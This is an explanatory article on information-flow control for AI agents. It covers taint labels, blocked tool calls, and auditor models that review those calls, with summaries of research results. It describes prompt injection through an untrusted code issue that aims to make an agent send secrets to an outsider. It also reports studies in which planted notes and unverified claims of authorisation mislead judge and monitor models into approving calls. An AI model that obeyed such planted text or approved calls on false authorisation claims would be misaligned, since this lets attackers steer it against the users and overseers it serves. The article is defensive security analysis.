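# Auditor models that review blocked tool calls when the context contains untrusted data

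## Prompt injection, tainted context and blocked tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's task by calling tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, edit a file, send a message or move money. Agents often read text written by strangers, which can contain instructions that the user never gave. Some developers therefore use a policy that blocks the agent's more dangerous tools once the agent has read anything from a source the user does not control, but many of the blocked calls are harmless. An auditor is a second model that examines a blocked call and decides whether to allow it. The auditor may need to read the stranger's text to judge the call, and that text can mislead the auditor as well as the agent.

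### Agents and planted instructions

In an agent, the model requests tool calls and the application runs them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the usual arrangement as a loop. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either text for the user or a request to call a tool with certain arguments. If it requests a call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model writes a final answer.

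The application executes the tool calls, so ordinary code can intercept a model's request before it runs. But the loop is also vulnerable, because every tool result is added to the model's context, the text from which the model chooses all its later steps.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text in data that the model will read, worded to make the model act against its user's wishes. On a public software project, for example, anyone may file an issue (a bug report or request). Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "fix issue 41", which a stranger wrote. The issue describes a crash in the project's parser (the code that reads input files), but it might also contain an instruction meant for the agent. A human reader would see a normal bug report with a strange footer, but the model receives one continuous string, with no syntax to separate the report from the instruction.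 Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) works through a very similar case.

Microsoft's developer article *Information-flow control* describes a demonstration in which a stranger opened an issue in a public code repository. The agent that handled the issue also had access to a private repository, and it copied private data into a public comment.

Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions, add warnings to the agent's system prompt, or scan incoming text with a classifier. These defences make a successful attack less likely but don't rule it out. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated a combination of two such defences with a 100% success rate and twelve others with similar ease.

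### Label, propagate, check

Information-flow control, a computer security technique used since the 1970s, does not depend on the model noticing an attack. Costa and colleagues built it into an agent design called FIDES, and Microsoft now ships an experimental version in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents.

The system first gives each piece of data two labels. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label records who may read it, either as a level (public or secret) or as a list of readers. Both labels depend on where the data came from, not its wording. The user's request counts as trusted, and the body of issue 41 counts as untrusted even if it is entirely honest.

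The second step is propagation. When the agent produces something new from labelled data, the result takes the most restrictive combination of its sources' labels. If z derives from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ stands for a label and ⊔, the "join", is the combining operation. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, so a single untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted. Reader lists combine by intersection, because a person should see the result only if that person could have seen every source. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

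Microsoft gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but has no authorisation to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes carries the reader list

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

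Marco is not on the list, so the agent is not allowed to send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the list would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent it.

The third step is the check before acting. A policy engine, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, compares the labels on each requested call with the limits set for that tool. In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, a call to tool f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ passes if ℓ ⊑ π(f) and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument. Here ℓ is the label of the context that produced the call, ℓᵢ is the label of argument aᵢ, the π terms are the limits, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". Two policies cover most practical cases:

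- Trusted action: the call may run only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. This suits tools with serious consequences, such as paying a bill or deleting a file.
- Permitted flow: a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is on the data's reader list.

For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues allow a call if the context is trusted or if the recipients are on the data's reader list. In a trusted context, the user presumably intended to send the document to a new reader. Once the agent has read untrusted text, that can no longer be presumed, so the recipients must already be on the list. Calls without serious consequences are always allowed.

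An attacker who controls the text of issue 41 does not control its label, so no wording can get a call past the check. The strict form of this property is called noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted data cannot change which sensitive actions run. Costa and colleagues tested the check on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attacks planted in the data. There were 152 successful attacks against a plain agent without the check and none with it. Both counts exclude cases that the researchers inspected and judged to be scoring errors or actions that their policy permitted.

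That result depends on correct labels and covers only the agent's actions, so planted text can still distort a summary that the agent shows its user. According to Microsoft's documentation, the output of an unlabelled tool is untrusted by default, although the launch post of May 2026 had described such a tool as trusted. Treating the output as untrusted is safer but blocks more calls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the failure that comes with such defaults as silent over-blocking.

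### Why the policy blocks harmless calls

Nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's context produced which part of its answer. FIDES therefore labels each output with the join of the labels on everything in the context, so a single untrusted item makes the output untrusted. After the agent reads issue 41, every later request it makes is labeled untrusted, including requests it would have made whatever the issue contained. Microsoft lists this among the known limitations of its release and says it lasts for the rest of the run unless someone explicitly drops the issue from the context. Researchers call the effect over-tainting or label creep.

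Confidentiality labels work the same way. If the agent tries to send Marco only a thank-you, the reply still carries the list {Alex} because the agent wrote it after reading Priya's email, so the engine blocks it just as it would block a leak.

Suppose the agent reads issue 41, finds the bug and then requests three tool calls. Each call falls under the trusted-action policy or sends data out, and the policy blocks all three.

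| Call | Why the policy blocks it | What the call would do |
|---|---|---|
| A: push an edited parser to the working branch | The context is untrusted | Harmless: it delivers the fix that the user asked for |
| B: send the file of secrets to an outside address | The context is untrusted, and the recipient is not on the file's reader list | Harmful: it gives passwords and access keys to an outsider |
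| C: install a package that the issue names | The context is untrusted | Unclear: the package may be a missing component or a malicious program |

Calls A and C have the same integrity label, so a rule based on integrity treats them the same way. Call B also fails the reader test, but so does the thank-you to Marco, so failing that test doesn't prove that a call is harmful. The three calls differ in their content and their relation to the user's request, and the policy engine doesn't examine either.

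A better agent design can avoid some of these blocks. FIDES stores untrusted tool results in named variables, which the agent can pass to other tools without reading them. The agent can also ask a quarantined model with no tools questions about the results. This way, an agent can forward three emails to a colleague and keep its own context trusted. The method works less well when the next step depends on what the data contains. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data-dependent, and in AgentDojo they make up 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and about 43% of the tasks in both banking and Slack. "Fix issue 41" is data-dependent because the agent has to learn from the issue what needs fixing.

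### How much work is lost or sent to a person

Costa and colleagues also ran the AgentDojo tasks without attacks, so every task that failed because of the check was legitimate. The figures are the percentage of tasks that an agent built on GPT-4o completed, averaged over five runs.

| Environment | Plain agent, no check | Plain agent, check on | FIDES, no check | FIDES, check on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
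| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 |

With the policy check on, the plain agent lost about half of its office tasks and more than three quarters of its Slack tasks. It lost none of its travel tasks, because the policy there lets many tools run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data leaks. FIDES lost much less, though it completed fewer tasks even without the check because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables.

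A stronger model helped FIDES but did little for the plain agent. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES under the check rose from 41% to 68% in travel, while the plain agent stayed at 37.5% in banking and fell slightly in Slack, to 17.1%. The plain agent's result is unsurprising, since a more capable model does not remove the taint from the context. The researchers inspected the tasks that FIDES failed and found that in most of them the policy had worked as designed. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and reading the file is enough to make the policy block the payment.

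The exact percentages depend partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked every field of a given type as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used that type, so one attack through the body of an email made all email bodies untrusted. A company that could treat some senders as trusted would presumably lose fewer tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues object that published results compare an agent that may never ask for help with an unprotected agent that runs every call freely. Many deployed agents instead ask a person before any consequential action. The researchers' main measure is therefore the number of calls that need a person's approval, summed over the tasks the agent completes. They measured this without attacks and assumed that the person would approve every such call. For an agent under the policy, the total is thus the number of harmless calls that the policy would have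 blocked.

With GPT-5, a plain agent that asked before every consequential call needed 52 approvals over the benchmark. When it asked only about calls that failed the policy check, it needed about 40. Results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 13 or 14), but o3-mini and o4-mini showed drops of a similar size. The policy reduced interruptions but still blocked about 40 harmless calls.

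In the same experiments, one correct decision on a blocked call per task would recover most of the lost work. Under the policy, the plain GPT-5 agent completed 43.4% of the tasks with no approvals, 66.2% with at most one approval per task and 72.3% with no limit on approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the labels and policies into account when it plans. It can ask the user to endorse a document (declare it trusted) instead of approving each call that follows from it. With GPT-5, it needed about 7 approvals and completed 72.7% of the tasks without any. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark of browser tasks such as upvoting a post, because no task there required the agent to read the untrusted content before choosing its next step.

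Good planning thus removes many, perhaps most, of the blocks, but some remain. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations that varied the size of an agent system, its connections and the distribution of tools among its agents. These choices strongly affected how much the labels reduced the system's usefulness, with correlations of up to 0.96 between structural features and the loss of usefulness. No design prevented the loss entirely, and the paper concludes that such systems also need ways to relax labels. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists principled policies for relaxing labels safely among the open problems.

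### Refuse, ask a person or ask an auditor

A developer can respond in three ways when the policy engine blocks a call. The simplest is to refuse the call, which is the default in Microsoft's framework. The engine returns an error and the tool does not run, but the agent can then look for another way to reach its goal. Refusal always stops call B, but it also stops call A, so the programmer who asked for a fix to issue 41 does not get one.

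Another setting in the same framework asks the user whether to override a block, showing the name of the tool and the label that caused the block. An attentive programmer would approve A, reject B and probably look up the package in C. But a single email can trigger many prompts. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential call. A user who does not endorse the email gets ten separate prompts. The researchers warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts begin to approve them without reading.

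The remaining option is to ask an auditor. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes one in a system that protects personal records. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing call, so the agent cannot skip the review. A model call separate from the agent's reasoning then receives the relevant protected records and the agent's proposed output. It returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, because an explanation could leak information about the records. The system asks the data owner only when a real decision about authorisation remains.

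An auditor for issue 41 would be useful if it allowed A and blocked B, and it could perhaps judge both from the user's request and the calls themselves. C is harder to judge because the reason for wanting the package is in the issue, and if the auditor reads the issue, the stranger's text enters its context too.

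## What an approval does to the policy's guarantee

The policy engine protects the programmer who asked for a fix to issue 41 by blocking every sensitive call once the agent has read the stranger's text. An auditor that approves call A, the push to the working branch, makes an exception to that rule. Computer scientists studied such exceptions long before agents existed, mostly in programming language design, and their work explains fairly precisely what protection is lost when an auditor approves a call.

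### Noninterference and its two exceptions

The idea of noninterference goes back to Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. In the plain version given by SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other part later sees. For an agent, the first part is whoever writes the tainted data and the second is the record of sensitive calls. Let u be the user's request, t the tainted data and R(u, t) the set of sensitive calls that run after the agent has read t. Noninterference then requires

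R(u, t) = R(u, t′) for every request u and any two texts t and t′.

The trusted-action policy meets this requirement trivially, because R(u, t) is always empty. The permitted-flow policy is looser, because t can influence whether a tainted agent sends data to readers authorised to see it.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Their system stops secret data from flowing directly into a public place, but an observer might still infer something from which tools the agent calls. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds some limit, the email's arrival reveals something about the budget even if the email doesn't mention it. Full noninterference would in effect forbid every publicly visible call after a confidential read, which the researchers considered too restrictive.

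Most useful programs need some exceptions. A password checker must reveal whether a guess was right, and even a "no" reveals a little about the password. Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, distinguish two kinds of exception. Declassification relaxes confidentiality by letting data reach someone its label excludes. Endorsement relaxes integrity by treating information as more trustworthy than the sources that influenced it. Letting the agent send Marco his thank-you would be a declassification, and approving call A endorses the agent's decision to push. Approving call B, which sends the file of secrets to an outside address, would declassify the secrets and endorse the agent's decision to send them.

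A system that allows either exception no longer has noninterference. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) therefore describes security by how much influence the exceptions give an attacker. It uses "control" for what the attacker can learn and "impact" for the attacker's influence on trusted parts of the system. With an auditor, the main worry is impact, which here means how far whoever wrote issue 41 can affect the calls that run.

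Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, show that exceptions need not ruin everything else. They compare two attackers on the same program p. The real attacker Aᵣ can change untrusted data freely, while the ideal attacker Aᵢ can act only at the points where the program endorses or declassifies. Their theorem has the form

for every Aᵣ there is an Aᵢ such that ⟦p | Aᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦p | Aᵢ⟧,

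where the brackets stand for everything the program outputs and leaks under that attack, and ≈ means equivalent behaviour. If a program passes their type checks, the stronger attacker gains nothing from the extra power, so a programmer can look for weaknesses at the exceptions. The machine-checked proof covers a small programming language, and nobody has a comparable proof for a language model. The lesson still seems to carry over. If ordinary code blocks every sensitive call from a tainted context unless an auditor approves it, the approvals are the only route by which t can affect those calls.

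### Robust declassification in a Teams channel

An attacker who can influence declassification might steer a program built to release one harmless value into releasing a secret instead, which Cecchetti and colleagues call laundering. Robust declassification rules this out by requiring that if an attacker cannot learn a secret with one attack, no other attack will reveal it either. Programming languages usually enforce this property by allowing declassification only at points that untrusted data has not influenced.

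Microsoft applies the idea to an agent that posts messages in Teams, its workplace chat service. Before each post, the policy engine works through three steps:

1. If the context is trusted, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members and allow the post if all of them may read the content.
3. Otherwise, ask a person, and list the members who would gain access.

In Microsoft's example, a tool call posts a line about a new model's launch date to a channel. The context is untrusted, and only two people are authorised to read the line. The post goes out if those two are the channel's only members, but if there is a third member, a person has to decide whether to allow it.

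The first step allows declassification, but planted text cannot have prompted it. But in the third step, an approval sends data to new readers at the request of an agent that has read untrusted text. Whether the declassification is still robust then depends on the judgement of the person, or of the auditor if a model replaces the person.

The older theory offers little help with that last step. Earlier definitions of robust declassification forbid endorsement altogether, according to *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021). The paper's more general definition permits some endorsements, but it still excludes programs that endorse and then declassify values an attacker may have influenced, and an auditor that approves the post does much the same thing.

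Cecchetti and colleagues propose a matching rule for endorsement, called transparent endorsement, under which a system should not endorse information that its provider could not have seen. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but a flawed program lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one", and the auctioneer endorses the result as if Bob had picked the number himself. Bob then always wins by the smallest possible margin. Call B is similar because the stranger cannot read the file of secrets, but the agent can, and a call prompted by the issue can carry the file's contents. An auditor that treats a call as the stranger's harmless suggestion would miss that its arguments contain information the stranger never had.

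### The set of calls an auditor would approve

An auditor's effect on the guarantee depends largely on whether it reads the tainted data t. The agent has read t, so the call a that it proposes depends on both u and t.

Consider first an auditor that sees only the request and the proposed call. Its approvable set is

S(u) = {a : the auditor approves a, given u}.

A blocked call runs only if it belongs to S(u), so R(u, t) ⊆ S(u) for every t. The stranger cannot add a call to S(u), but can still influence which of its calls the agent proposes, if any. Noninterference therefore fails if S(u) contains even one sensitive call that t can prompt or prevent.

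An auditor that also reads the tainted data has the approvable set

S(u, t) = {a : the auditor approves a, given u and t}.

Now the untrusted text t affects both the proposal and the set of proposals that would succeed. The only bound that holds for every possible text is the union of S(u, t) over all t, and nobody can list all the texts a stranger might write. The union could include every call the agent can make.

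Neither auditor preserves noninterference, but a developer can test in advance which calls the first one approves or denies. For the request "fix issue 41", the developer submits a range of harmful calls and records the verdicts. If the auditor denies call B, that result holds whatever the stranger later writes, because the auditor doesn't receive the stranger's text. A test of the second auditor shows only how it responds to one particular text t, and an attacker can choose a different t after the tests are over.

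This argument needs several qualifications. The call can contain text written by the tainted agent, such as the body of an email or the description of a code change. S(u) remains fixed, but it includes every harmful call whose wording would get it approved, so a tester has to vary the wording as well as the action. If the auditor also receives the agent's explanation, the relevant set contains every call that some explanation would get approved. If an application pastes the issue into the user's request, u itself contains tainted data and the distinction between the two auditors disappears.

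Language models can also give different verdicts on the same input, so each call has a probability of approval and S(u) has no sharp boundary. If an auditor wrongly approves a certain call in 1% of independent reviews and the agent can propose it 50 times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. An auditor that rejects a call in a single test may therefore still approve it when the agent tries repeatedly.

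For issue 41, an auditor that sees only the request and the call could reasonably approve call A. But S(u) would probably contain many possible pushes, including some that fix the crash but damage something else, and the stranger might influence which one the agent proposes. The auditor can exclude some of these if the call shows the full edit. A competent auditor excludes call B from S(u) because it has nothing to do with repairing a parser, and the issue can't change that because the auditor doesn't see it.

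The first auditor's firm boundary is a disadvantage on call C. Unless it can check the package somewhere else, it must give the same verdict whether the package is a missing component or a malicious program. Approving may let the stranger get a malicious package installed, while denying makes some honest repairs fail. An auditor that reads the issue sees the stated reason for installing the package, so it may approve more of the honest repairs. But the stranger supplied that reason, and the same text might also lead the auditor to approve call B.

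### How far one approval should reach

Even a correct verdict can do harm if the system applies it too widely. Let N(a) be the set of calls that may run without further review once the auditor has approved a. The agent can then reach any call in the union of N(a) over all approvable calls a, and this union may be much larger than S(u).

The narrowest approval covers only the exact call and expires after one use. If the tests fail and the agent has to push another edit, the auditor reviews that push too. The extra reviews take time and money, but the approval doesn't let whoever wrote the untrusted data trigger any other action.

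An approval could instead cover similar calls, such as further pushes to the same branch, but it is hard to decide which features have to match. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that permission depends on the piece of data, its source, the purpose, the destination and the field that carries it. For example, an agent may be allowed to use a customer's occupation to route a support request but not to pass it to a marketing service. An approval that matches only the tool's name would treat those two transfers as the same.

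The widest approval changes the label. If the auditor declares issue 41 trusted, the context becomes trusted and later calls pass the integrity check. In the example, this would be a serious mistake because, under a rule like the one for Teams, an approval meant for A would let B run without review. The planning agent Prudentia also accepts endorsement of a whole document, but a person takes responsibility for it.

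Costa and colleagues describe a more limited form, in which the system endorses a small answer extracted from the document. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer derived from tainted data, because it carries only one bit, but still block an unrestricted string from the same source. Whoever wrote the document can still cause the yes-or-no answer to be false.

### APPA: one ruling for one call

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy system built around the narrowest kind of approval. The system tracks labels much as FIDES does. When it blocks a call, it also identifies which permitted steps could clear the block, such as completing a missing prerequisite, cleaning the data with an approved program, moving a risky read into a separate branch of the agent, or asking an outside authority for a ruling. Reading more data never clears a block, because it cannot loosen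 the context's label.

The authority can be a set of fixed rules, a person or a second language model. It works in the following order:

1. The engine renders the call, which means that it produces the final form with every argument filled in.
2. The authority examines that exact call. A mandate, written before the run and stored outside the agent's control, limits which exceptions it may grant.
3. If the ruling covers every failed requirement, the engine records it and dispatches the call in the same step.
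4. The ruling expires. The label on the context stays as it was.

The check also covers data that the call will bring in. One of the researchers' test tools reads a confidential legal packet and emails it in a single operation. An engine that checked only the label as it stood before the call would allow the call, because no confidential data has been read yet. APPA first adds the label that the tool is declared to produce, so it blocks the call before the tool reads anything.

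Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a call that fails a release requirement, for example because of too little trust or an unauthorised recipient, can run only by using up rulings issued for that exact call. Labels never become less restrictive, so a requirement that failed before the approved call still fails after it, and the next such call needs a new ruling. They also prove that an agent cannot forge a ruling, widen a mandate or alter the call that the authority approved, even if an attacker controls its entire prompt.

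Let M be the set of calls that the mandate permits the authority to approve. Exceptional calls then stay within M for every t, even if the authority is a model that reads the tainted data and is misled by it. For issue 41, a mandate might let the auditor waive the trust requirement but never approve a recipient outside the company. Call B could not run, whatever the auditor concluded. Calls A and C would still depend on the auditor's judgement, so the mandate restores a guaranteed limit on exceptional calls but does not settle the hard case.

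The proof assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate and that the engine and the programs that clean or relabel data work correctly. It does not cover information that leaks through timing. Kravchenko and colleagues also place the authority in the trusted computing base, the parts that the proof takes on trust. The theorems therefore show that a ruling stays within its mandate and applies only once, but not that it is wise. They acknowledge that a model serving as an authority may err, and they describe their result as an authorised and audited release guarantee, "not general noninterference".

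An approved call can also affect later ones. If a policy requires a clearance record before anyone emails contract terms, an approved call that files the record satisfies that condition from then on. The researchers regard this as a legitimate result of the call, but an auditor that considers each call separately might overlook the later calls it makes possible.

In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, no attack on the protected agent succeeded in 1,320 episodes, and the agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, attacks succeeded in 30.0% to 39.5% of episodes when the researchers switched enforcement off. However, the researchers designed Bench-Corp around APPA's own mechanisms and ran the same 20 tasks repeatedly. The results also concern the whole system, so although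 one task requires an outside authority to approve a wire transfer, the absence of successful attacks across all 20 is weak evidence of how well a model would judge such requests.

### Binding an approval to a digest

A system needs to ensure that the call it runs is the one the auditor approved. APPA binds each ruling to a hash of the rendered call, which is a short string computed from the call's full text. Changing one character of an address or a file name almost certainly changes the hash, and the engine refuses any call whose hash doesn't match, so the agent cannot get approval for one recipient and then substitute another.

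A digest detects changes only to the content it covers. If the rendered call is "run the test script", its digest stays the same when somebody edits the script. The call for A should therefore identify the exact edit as well as the branch. Limiting each approval to a single use also helps, because it leaves little time for anything to change between the ruling and the action.

### AgentBouncer: approvals that spread

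*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), by contrast, reuses approvals. It protects coding agents by intercepting system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It does not track labels. A fixed list of 60 rules allows routine requests. An auditor, which the researchers call an arbiter, decides the rest by judging whether each is safe and necessary for the task.

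One command from the agent can trigger thousands of system calls, so reviewing each call separately is impractical. In runs without attacks, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per task. Fixed rules settled 96.69% of them, stored verdicts settled 3.28%, and the arbiter decided an average of 7.8 requests per task. Without the rules and stored verdicts, the reviews for one task would have taken about 25.5 hours and cost about $13.

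AgentBouncer stores each verdict until the agent finishes the task and reapplies it if the same request recurs. The arbiter can also extend an approval to a parent resource, such as the folder that contains the requested file, so similar operations on anything in that folder pass without review. For example, when a test program writes its first temporary file, the arbiter may approve the whole temporary folder because more files will follow. On average, each verdict settled more than a hundred later requests.

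Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of introducing them. They measured task success in separate runs without attacks.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without attack |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| Fixed rules only | 0.00% | 8.24% |
| Rules, arbiter and stored verdicts | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| The same, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as agent and arbiter | 7.65% | 87.06% |

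The second and third rows show how the arbiter's approvals affected task performance and security. With the rules alone, no attack succeeded, but the agent could hardly work because the system refused its attempts to write files. The arbiter restored the agent's performance to the level of an unprotected agent but let through 36 of the 340 attacks. Most of those 36 were partial steps that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without misusing the contents. No attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories. The last row changes the agent as well as the arbiter, so its higher task success is weak evidence about the arbiter.

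The stored verdicts caused 2 of the 36 failures. In one, the arbiter approved a harmless read of a file about the computer's processors and extended the approval to the whole system folder above it. A malicious tool later read a different setting in that folder, and AgentBouncer allowed it without a new review by the arbiter. The mistake was minor because the setting revealed only how much memory the machine reserves for crashes, but the same mechanism would apply to more valuable files.

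Reused verdicts can also go out of date. If an attacker replaces a script after the arbiter has approved running it, AgentBouncer will run the new version under the old approval. Joos and Pradel point out that the new script still has to make its own system calls to do damage, and any that the rules or stored verdicts do not cover go to the arbiter. APPA has no such check once a tool starts, which is one reason it needs accurate descriptions of what its tools do.

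A failure rate of 2 in 340 suggests that wide approvals need not be disastrous when they expire with the task and other checks remain. But none of these attacks was designed to exploit the stored verdicts, so the rate may understate the risk from an attacker who knows about them.

AgentBouncer's arbiter does not see tool outputs, so it closely resembles the auditor with the fixed set S(u). But it receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation, and planted text can influence all three. In two of the four groups of attacks, the researchers put the planted text in the task description. Attacks succeeded in 14.12% of those cases, compared with 7.06% in the other two groups.

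## How tainted data can influence the model that judges it

Unlike AgentBouncer's arbiter, an auditor that reads issue 41 receives everything the stranger wrote. That text can distort the verdict in four ways:

- Obedience: the auditor follows an instruction in the text.
- False testimony: the auditor accepts a false statement of fact, or a false statement that somebody gave permission.
- Shifted standard: wording that adds no relevant facts makes the auditor more lenient or more strict.
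- Shared blind spot: the text that misled the agent also misleads the auditor, because both come from the same model family and tend to make the same mistakes.

A defence against one kind of influence may not stop the others. For example, an auditor that never follows instructions in untrusted data can still accept the claims in that data as true.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. David C (2025) of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have nothing equivalent. A model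 receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any untrusted text as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them.

A developer can put markers around untrusted text or warn the model about it, but the markers and the warning are also tokens in the sequence, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such measures useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

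In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. None of the models they tested did this well. Prompting and fine-tuning either barely improved the separation or made the models less useful.

A later design, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025), changes the model itself by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, the lists of numbers that represent those tokens inside the model. The same word is therefore represented differently in an instruction than in data. This improved the separation of instructions from data without a loss of performance and made the models more robust on prompt injection benchmarks. However, training still determines what the model does with the distinction. Even a perfect distinction would mainly help stop an auditor from obeying instructions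 in the data. The auditor would still read the data for information, which may be false.

### Obeying text in the data

Most of the evidence on obedience comes from model judges, which compare or grade answers written by other models. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, asked judges to choose the better of two answers, then added a note to the worse answer, addressed to the evaluator, and counted how many correct verdicts the note reversed. The test covered ordinary language models and 14 decision models, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing text. The table shows some of the results, along with each judge's accuracy on JudgeBench, one of the test's two benchmarks.

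| Judge | Kind | Accuracy without the note (%) | Correct verdicts reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Language model | 94.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Language model | 84.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 70.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Small language model | 65.6 | 77.3 |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 84.6 | 0.4 |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 82.3 | 23.3 |
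| Mercury-Decide | Decision model | 79.7 | 49.0 |

A model's accuracy was a poor predictor of its resistance to the note. Haiku was much less accurate than Mercury-Decide, but the note reversed far fewer of Haiku's verdicts. Five decision models resisted the note about as well as the large language models, while the other nine lost between 16.7% and 49.0% of their correct verdicts. Asking several narrow questions about each answer instead of one overall question reduced this rate for every vulnerable decision model except one.

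These judges graded answers, not tool calls, and Subramanian wrote the notes for this study instead of using an established set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed in experiments that defences tested on fixed attacks often fail against tailored ones, so a determined attacker would probably exceed the 0.4% for Opus 5.5.

OpenAI reports a similar weakness in a deployed auditor. Its coding agent, Codex, has an Auto-review mode in which a separate agent decides whether a command may run outside the sandbox (the restricted area where Codex normally works). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that red-teaming, in which people and automated systems try to make a product fail, found cases where attackers could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI is working on fixes but does not expect such systems to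 provide "deterministic guarantees". The post does not say whether the reviewer followed the attackers' instructions or accepted their false claims.

### Accepting false testimony

Suppose issue 41 contains the claim that the project's maintainers have approved the package in call C. The claim isn't a command, so an auditor that ignores every instruction in the issue may still accept it. If the claim were true, it would be a good reason to approve the call, so the auditor needs to check it.

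In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured how model monitors respond to such claims. The test used 40 actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard. Hu showed each monitor the same action in four versions: with no claim of authorisation, a claim marked as unverified, a claim with no marking, and a claim marked as verified. The table gives the average approval rate for five of the eleven monitors, in percent.

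| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Bare claim | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Without the warning, all five monitors treated a bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B approved nearly everything even when the note described the authorisation as unverified. But the warning also reduced Llama's approval of 16 harmless actions from 70% to 40%. It seems to have made Llama more cautious in general without helping it tell risky actions from safe ones.

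Hu found a smaller effect on ATBench, where each item pairs a user's request with a proposed tool call. An unsupported claim of authorisation raised the average approval rate for unsafe items from 53.0% to 73.5% across nine monitors. This task is closer to an auditor's job, although the monitors approved more than half of the unsafe items even without the claim.

A label marking a claim as unverified can be lost without an attacker. Hu had one model summarise labelled claims and another compress them for storage. Three monitors then approved between 57% and 81% of the risky actions, compared with at most 5% when the label was intact. Telling the monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect in two Qwen models, made it worse in a smaller one and led Llama to reject many legitimate requests. Most of the monitors were small open models, so the exact rates may not apply to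 the models companies now use as auditors.

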